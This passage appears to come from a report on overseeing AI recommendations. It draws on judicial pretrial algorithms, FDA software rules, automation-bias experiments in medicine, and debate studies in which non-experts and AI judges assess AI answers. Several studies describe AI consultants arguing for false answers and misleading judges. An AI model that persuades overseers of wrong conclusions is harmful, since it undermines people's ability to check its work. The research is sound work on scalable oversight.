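In parts of the United States, judges also deal with reasoning they cannot check when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk of release, and the judge may follow its recommendation or override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less to especially striking events.

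The study supports deferring to an algorithm with a measured record, except when there is independent evidence for overriding it. It also shows that this exception is hard to apply, since most of the judges who overrode the algorithm presumably believed they had good reason to. Some of these overrides may not have been mistakes, because a judge can legitimately care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as what detention does to a defendant's children. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it by comparing judges who received similar cases.

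### What carries over to overseeing AI

A court has an advantage over the hospital manager because the opposing party wants the evidence to fail. In *Engilis*, Monsanto had a strong incentive to find out that the doctor had not ruled out obesity. No one has a similar incentive to find faults in the sepsis proposal unless the hospital pays them to look.

An opponent does not necessarily help a listener who cannot follow the argument. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which an expert presented either a sound or a flawed study. Some versions added an opposing expert, and in one of these the opposing expert criticised the study's method. Adding the opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the first expert, whether the study was sound or flawed. If the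 hospital hires a critic, the manager should therefore ask for specific faults that someone can check, because a critic who only sounds doubtful will lower confidence in good proposals too.

A lawyer can cross-examine a human expert about an assumption, but an AI's answers under questioning may be no more faithful to its actual reasoning than its first explanation. However, anyone with access can run the system again. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, a financial expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but could not recall what he had typed or explain how the program worked. The judge put a simple investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, all around $950,000. The differences were too small to matter much, but the test took minutes and required no knowledge of neural networks. Reruns also allow tests that no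 lawyer can do with a witness. A hospital could change one assumption at a time in the sepsis analysis and rerun it hundreds of times.

Courts struggle to learn from their mistakes. A judge decides one case at a time and seldom finds out whether the evidence was right, because the verdict usually ends the matter. This is partly why courts kept accepting bite-mark evidence for decades. The hospital treats sepsis every week and records who dies, so it can build the track record that courts mostly lacked. The poor record of judicial gatekeeping is therefore weaker evidence against overseers who get regular feedback. It is much more relevant to a board deciding whether to release a powerful AI model, since that decision is rare and its worst consequences may happen only once.

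Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert has to show that the expert's method is reliable, and the judge need not show that the expert is wrong. A hospital can put the same burden on its supplier, and it could use much of the Rule 707 draft note as a list of demands. The supplier would have to show that the training data represent the hospital's patients, that the tests took place in similar conditions, that someone can reproduce the output, and that independent evaluators have had access to the system. But the courts' more-likely-than-not standard is too low for the sepsis protocol, because it sets the threshold at one half and the manager needs about 0.91 with the losses used there.

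Somebody at the hospital must still be able to understand what the supplier sends. A validation study is much easier to follow than forty pages of survival models, but surveys and experiments on judges suggest that an intelligent professional without scientific training may still miss a serious flaw in such a study. The hospital could test for this beforehand using Kovera and McAuliff's design. It would give the manager several short validation reports, some sound and some with a planted flaw such as a missing comparison group, and see whether the manager treats them differently.

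## What happens when clinicians cannot check a recommendation

Judges occasionally rule on an unfamiliar method, but a hospital doctor may receive many software recommendations in one shift. Doctors also have some training in the subject, which most judges lack. US law makes the doctor's ability to check a recommendation one condition for leaving the software unregulated.

### The US test for unregulated software

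The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart monitor's trace.
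2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

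The FDA interprets the fourth criterion more loosely than its wording suggests. It recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The description of the method can be as general as "AI/ML techniques". A doctor could therefore learn a good deal about the software's track record without being able to follow how it reached a recommendation. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the logic applied to their patient. This is easy to show for software that matches patients to a guideline and much harder for a neural network.

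Software that fails the test remains a device, and its maker can sell it only with the FDA's clearance or approval, unless it belongs to an exempt type. This escalates the question to the FDA, which can demand studies no ward doctor could run, and clinics can then defer to the software based on the result. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, describes a system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist rereading its results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed for FDA review.

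Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion however well it explains itself, so it always remains a device.

### What changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA was wary of software that gave clinicians a single recommendation instead of a list, because it thought this made them more prone to automation bias, as Mondaq's *Developers Take Note* explains. Critics argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the Act, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

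Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules for it. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA also moved its concern about time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. In an emergency, a clinician has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few routine measurements can therefore go unregulated, but not if it predicts trouble within 24 hours. A sepsis alarm also remains regulated as a device.

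The exemption usefully rewards makers for documenting their data and tests. It also rewards them for wording product descriptions to fit the criteria, because the criteria depend on what the maker intends. A maker can label a recommendation as something for the doctor "to consider" even if most doctors will accept it without checking. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis as intended. A good test would include planted errors.

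The sepsis proposal does not fit this scheme well. The fourth criterion is about health professionals treating individual patients, while the hospital manager is setting a policy for all patients.

### Following wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond to bad advice. As Sánchez describes the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

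The last column below combines the two results in proportion to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Anyone who always accepted the suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

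RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* (2023) reports that bad suggestions misled even the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average. But the readers also rejected about a fifth of the good suggestions. Although the AI was wrong 30% of the time, the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. This comparison doesn't include how well the readers would have done alone, so it cannot show whether the advice helped or harmed them overall. The AI's error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

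Experience protected readers better in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

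An AI can also mislead a doctor by failing to mark something. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% without the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in ordinary screening, but the result is still a reason not to treat the absence of a warning as harmless.

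In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. Training may not solve the problem. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, those who received wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

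### Whether an explanation helps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize bad AI recommendations. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw AI predictions, some of which came from a deliberately biased model that, for example, treated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

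The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations reduced the loss by about two points, which could easily be chance. Most clinicians apparently did not treat a heat map over an irrelevant part of the chest as a warning, though they should have.

Explanations may also add little when the AI system is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Both experiments used pictures that highlight influential regions, so other kinds of explanation might work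 better. Still, the results support London's view that hospitals should put measured accuracy first.

### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but the AI predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

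Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave their own impression too much weight compared with the AI's prediction, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

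A trial with a language model had a similar result. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases to work through with their usual reference sources, and randomly assigned some of them to use GPT-4 as well. Sánchez reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

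How doctors work with AI may matter more than whether they have access to it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI assess each case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% with ordinary reference sources. The AI alone scored 90%, so there was still no sign that adding a doctor made it more accurate.

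The gap can be much wider on hard cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and a paper in *Science* describe MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system decides what to ask the patient, orders tests based on the answers and revises its hypotheses as it goes. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it made the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with access to textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without it. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

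These physicians were generalists, and TechCrunch objected that hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams (Park, 2026, *의사보다 낫네*, "Better than doctors"). The study is therefore good evidence that generalists should not trust their own first impression of a rare disease over the AI's, but it is weaker evidence against consulting a specialist.

Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard on a ward. Someone had already solved each journal case and written down the findings that mattered. Real patients forget symptoms, laboratories lose samples, and many people with alarming complaints have nothing seriously wrong. Because every journal case has a remarkable diagnosis, the set cannot show how often the system would wrongly suspect a rare disease in somebody with indigestion. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*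 (2026) points out that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could start to answer that question.

### Alerts that nobody has time for

Doctors reject advice most often when it arrives as a routine alert. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts on outpatient prescriptions. Reviewers judged roughly half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. If that sample was representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the alerts in the study.

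Most of these alerts come from simple rules, such as one that warns when two drugs interact, and a doctor could check any of them. But there are so many that an overseer who can follow each recommendation may still end up excluding most of them.

Overriding a poor system is often right. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently tested it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for every real one. By the threshold in the section on costs, a doctor should still respond to an alert if missing sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as examining a patient needlessly. It probably is for any single alert, but after weeks of false alarms the doctor may stop looking.

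Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how often the model was wrong. The hospital could have worked this out from its own records. A hospital must measure a system's accuracy before it can tell whether doctors who override the alerts are ignoring a good tool or sensibly working around a bad one.

### Fixing the rule in advance

The doctors in these experiments had to decide case by case how much to trust the AI. A clinic can instead decide beforehand how to handle each AI score. The MASAI trial in Sweden did this with breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

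Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to the usual two readers. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the number of readings by 44%.

The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, because a method could find more cancers at screening and still miss more of the dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. They had decided in advance to treat the AI method as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The data ruled out a rate more than 18% higher, so the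 method narrowly passed. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

The raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* are a reason for some caution. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), which could be chance. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they didn't need.

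MASAI combines deferring with escalating. The clinic defers to the AI on how many people should look at a scan, but a radiologist still decides whether it shows cancer. Nobody has to understand why a scan scored 7 rather than 10. A wrong score usually means the patient misses out on a second reader, which is much less serious than a wrong diagnosis. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of this sorting from the effect of the marks on the scans.

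The rule also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions on Norwegian screening data. The older one, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Both gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that installs an update therefore changes which women get a second reader, even if the written rule stays the same.

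Results may also differ elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled earlier studies of how likely such systems are to rank a random scan with cancer above a random healthy one. The average probability was about 0.89, but in a new programme it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A clinic should test the system on its own past scans before copying the Swedish rule.

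Another arrangement keeps the AI's opinion from influencing the first readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a preset limit, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. This saves less work than MASAI's method but gives a more independent opinion.

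A clinic can get good results with AI and still become more dependent on it. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres who began using AI to spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed, and nobody knows whether the decline lasted. If it reflects lost skill, using the AI made excluding it a worse option.

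### Whom jurors blame

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation may also consider the risk of being sued. In principle, the doctor could be liable for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one. Courts have decided few such cases, so researchers have asked mock jurors to judge hypothetical ones.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient came to harm. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard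 dose.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. If the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% sided with the patient. If the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed, about 73% did. For lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Telling participants how often the AI's flags were false made them much more lenient toward the radiologist who missed the bleed, but made no clear difference for the cancer.

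Both experiments suggest that jurors judge doctors more harshly for disagreeing with an AI, at least when the AI was right or had recommended the usual treatment. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits has reason to follow up everything the AI flags, because patients seldom sue over an unnecessary scan. This pushes doctors to defer to the AI, especially to its warnings, even when their own reading is better. Sánchez finds it plausible that AI will increase defensive testing but notes that nobody has tested this. The mock jurors also read short written scenarios alone, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial.

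Hospitals could reduce the pressure by having doctors record why they overrode a recommendation. Daniel Sokol, whose article on medical negligence Sánchez cites, advises doctors to be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting AI advice beyond the fact that the AI gave it. A court could then consider the recorded reason, and the hospital would learn which reasons tend to be right.

### Overseers who are not experts

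Clinicians are experts, so a radiologist who cannot follow the AI's reasoning can still read the mammogram. The hospital manager has no comparable way to judge the sepsis analysis, so only some of the medical findings apply to the manager.

The evidence on wrong advice probably applies even more strongly to managers. In the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead, and they still had medical training. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not reliably notice a crude bias even when a picture pointed to it, so a manager should not expect to find a subtler one by reading forty pages of statistics.

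The tendency to underweight good advice is harder to generalize to managers. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment preferred their own reading of the X-ray, but a manager with no opinion about the antibiotic has no judgment of their own to prefer. The manager may still reject good advice out of caution or fear of blame. The finding that AI alone often does better than a doctor with AI is, if anything, more relevant to a manager, who knows less about the decision than a doctor would. But that finding applies only when someone has measured the AI on the same kind of question, as the researchers in these trials did.

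Some serious flaws take little expertise to discover. Sánchez describes a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted future medical costs and used them as a measure of illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors who saw the scores one at a time could not have noticed the problem, but a manager might have noticed it by asking what the program had learned to predict and whether that was what the hospital wanted to know.

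Preset rules transfer best because they do not depend on the overseer's judgement in each case. Before the next proposal arrives, the hospital could decide that changes to staff timetables take effect if the system's record on timetables is good enough, and that any change to drug treatment goes to the statistician. It would have only forty past proposals to base these rules on, while the Swedish trial, MASAI, had data on more than 100,000 women. The rules would at least stop the manager from deciding whether to ask for help based on how convincing the forty pages seem.

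## Experiments with non-experts judging AI answers

The hospital manager is more like the volunteers in another set of experiments than like clinicians. These volunteers judged AI answers on subjects they had never studied. Researchers have mostly tested two kinds of help for such people, an explanation from the AI and a debate between two AIs.

### Explanations that a reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person check the answer. In its example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to agree or disagree. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the AI found the path.

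The path is a certificate, like a proof that Lean can check, because a path that crosses no walls proves there is a way through. A path that crosses a wall shows only that the AI's explanation is wrong, since there may be another way through.

Most explanations do not allow this kind of check. For example, a program that looks for fake reviews may highlight the words that influenced it, but the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake.

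Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people check its answer. In all five where it did, people using the AI and its explanation did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one about treating sepsis, they did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, without the explanation.

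The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and did so when the results were already public. But their theory also predicts that an explanation will help most when checking is much easier than solving, and a 2023 maze experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues supports this. Highlighted paths reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the mazes were hard, but made little difference when people could solve the maze almost as quickly as they could check the path.

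An explanation is not useful just because the task is hard. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation took as much effort as reading the passage, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without checking the explanation or reading the passage.

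The manager can check almost nothing in the forty pages on sepsis. A list of twenty patients whom the analysis counted as receiving antibiotics late would be more useful, because a ward nurse could look up when each patient got the first dose.

### Persuasive reasons

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested written explanations on a task where nobody can check the answer quickly. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries to a competition for projects with social benefits. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

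Accounts of the result differ. According to the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than the people working alone, and the explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often without improving their decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes what appears to be a later version of the paper, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not. So the explanations either added nothing or cancelled the benefit of the AI's advice.

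The explanations mainly made evaluators more willing to follow the AI's advice to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Each of these rejections was a false acceptance of the AI's advice. Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that persuasive text replaced people's own checking. However, the panel's opinion was the only standard of correctness, and experts can also misjudge an unusual idea.

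Two other experiments found no gain in accuracy from written reasons. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems like those on the American law school admission test. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer did about as well as those who saw only the answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that a language model's explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with a prediction alone, however persuasive they were.

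### Debating over a hidden text

In the earliest tests of debate, judges answered questions about a long story they had no time to read. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short written debates did not help the judges.

Later experiments had better results. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the quoted parts of the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, a set-up called consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar experiment, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help.

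Fok and Weld's theory fits these results, because a judge can check that a quotation is genuine and see whether it answers the question. But the debaters were partly supplying evidence the judge lacked. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks where the judge could see all the material, and found that debate had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly. The hospital manager, who has all forty pages, is in the same position as those judges.

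### People who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. The debate condition ran as follows:

1. Each judge said which of two general claims was true, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.
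2. The judge chose between two more specific statements on the same subject, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely paid for research into them, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The judge read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each arguing for one statement in at most 100 words per round.
4. The judge chose again and gave a new confidence.

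The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started out believing the false general claim. In an ordinary sample, most judges might already have known the answers, and a high score after the debate would then have shown little about its effect. The balance also let the researchers count how many judges the debate misled.

The experiments produced 507 human judgements in all, but the main comparisons rest on much smaller groups.

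| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Voted in threes after a debate (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Voted in the same threes, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate corrected 19 of the 92 judges and misled 4. Consultancy corrected 16 of 80 and misled 18. It also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, although they became slightly less accurate.

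This is fairly good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but not that it made them reliable. With 92 judges, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Judges who began with the false general claim improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right.

Such a weak signal would seldom affect the manager's decision. Suppose the manager judged a debate about the sepsis proposal and was right 57.6% of the time, both when the proposal was sound and when it was not. A favourable verdict would multiply the odds that the proposal is sound by 0.576/0.424, or about 1.36, and an unfavourable one would divide them by 1.36. With losses of 10 and 1, the manager needs odds of at least 10 to 1 to defer. The verdict could therefore change the decision only if the probability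 before the debate was between about 0.88 and 0.93. Whichever AI won, the manager would defer at 0.95 and exclude at 0.50.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something more general. After the debate, another 89 judges answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, but a group of that size could reach this score by chance.

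### Votes and confidence

The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the members never met. Three people who are each right 60% of the time, and make mistakes independently, would be right about 65% of the time by majority vote, so the gain is roughly what averaging alone would produce. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority did.

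The accuracy of voting also depends on who is in the group. The weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time when most members had begun with the true general claim, but 44.4% when most had begun with the false one. Discussion did not solve this in a separate condition, where people talked for three to ten minutes after the debate and their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which cases to pass on. Judges who had read debates answered correctly 61.3% of the time overall. Answers with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. The less confident answers were therefore right about 56% of the time.

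An overseer could keep the confident verdicts and escalate the rest. If an expert who is right 95% of the time took the less confident cases, overall accuracy would be about 89%. For every hundred cases, the expert would read about 28 fewer than if they judged them all, and there would be five or six more errors. That is probably not worthwhile given the manager's losses, though it could suit a rater labelling thousands of training answers.

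However, confidence after a one-sided argument would be a poor reason to skip the expert, because confidence rose most in the consultancy group. An overseer who wants to rely on confidence to make that decision should first test it on cases with known answers, using the same kind of advice.

### Claims that people already have opinions about

Most people in Carro and colleagues' experiments had little reason to care about exascale computers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges could question the AIs, which were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

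Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference between the methods came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy dropped from 63.4% to about 56% after consultancy. The sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods was small enough to be due to chance.

Consultants who argued for wrong answers often misled the judges. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it; the judge abandoned the right answer in about half of them. Over all sessions, judges accepted the consultant's answer about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Compared with the AI judges in Iyengar's data on maths problems, they were slightly worse at accepting right answers and worse at rejecting wrong ones.

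These consultants were right in only about half the sessions. If they had been right 95% of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way, the judges would have scored about 82%, well below the 95% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Using their own judgement would have been better than deferring only if the consultant was right less than about 70% of the time. These estimates are rough, because judges might trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right.

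The judges were also too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which averages the squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they consulted a single AI. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

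### AI systems as judges

If people judge debates poorly, a developer might use weaker AI models as judges instead. In Rahman and colleagues' second study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate. AI judges without these personas scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

Carro and colleagues had less success. Without any instruction about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debates to 78.9% after, a drop just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

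The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate. For the same reason, anyone who only wanted the right answers to these questions would have done better to ask Claude Sonnet 4 than to rely on any of the groups of people. This supports deferring to an AI on questions whose answers are already widely available, but it is little help with the sepsis proposal, which depends on one hospital's unpublished records.

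AI judges on panels often gave way to the majority, as people on committees can. The researchers told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief and others a false one, then had them discuss the debates in groups of three. Judges in the minority gave way 25.8% of the time when they had the right answer and 17.7% of the time when they had the wrong one. When the researchers required a unanimous verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

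Discussion improved seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members also had different personas, so the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped. An overseer who escalates to several AIs should still use different models and collect their verdicts separately before any discussion.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for its own answer. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, adding a critic cut the judge's rate of false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points without making the judge refuse noticeably more right answers. The manager needs this kind of improvement most, because a false acceptance is ten times as bad as refusing a right answer.

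Most of that benefit came from the critic's first message, and adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge had done its own checking for at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for at most 31% with one. For code and logic puzzles, it is therefore sensible to try one independent critique first, provided that someone measures whether the judge checks it.

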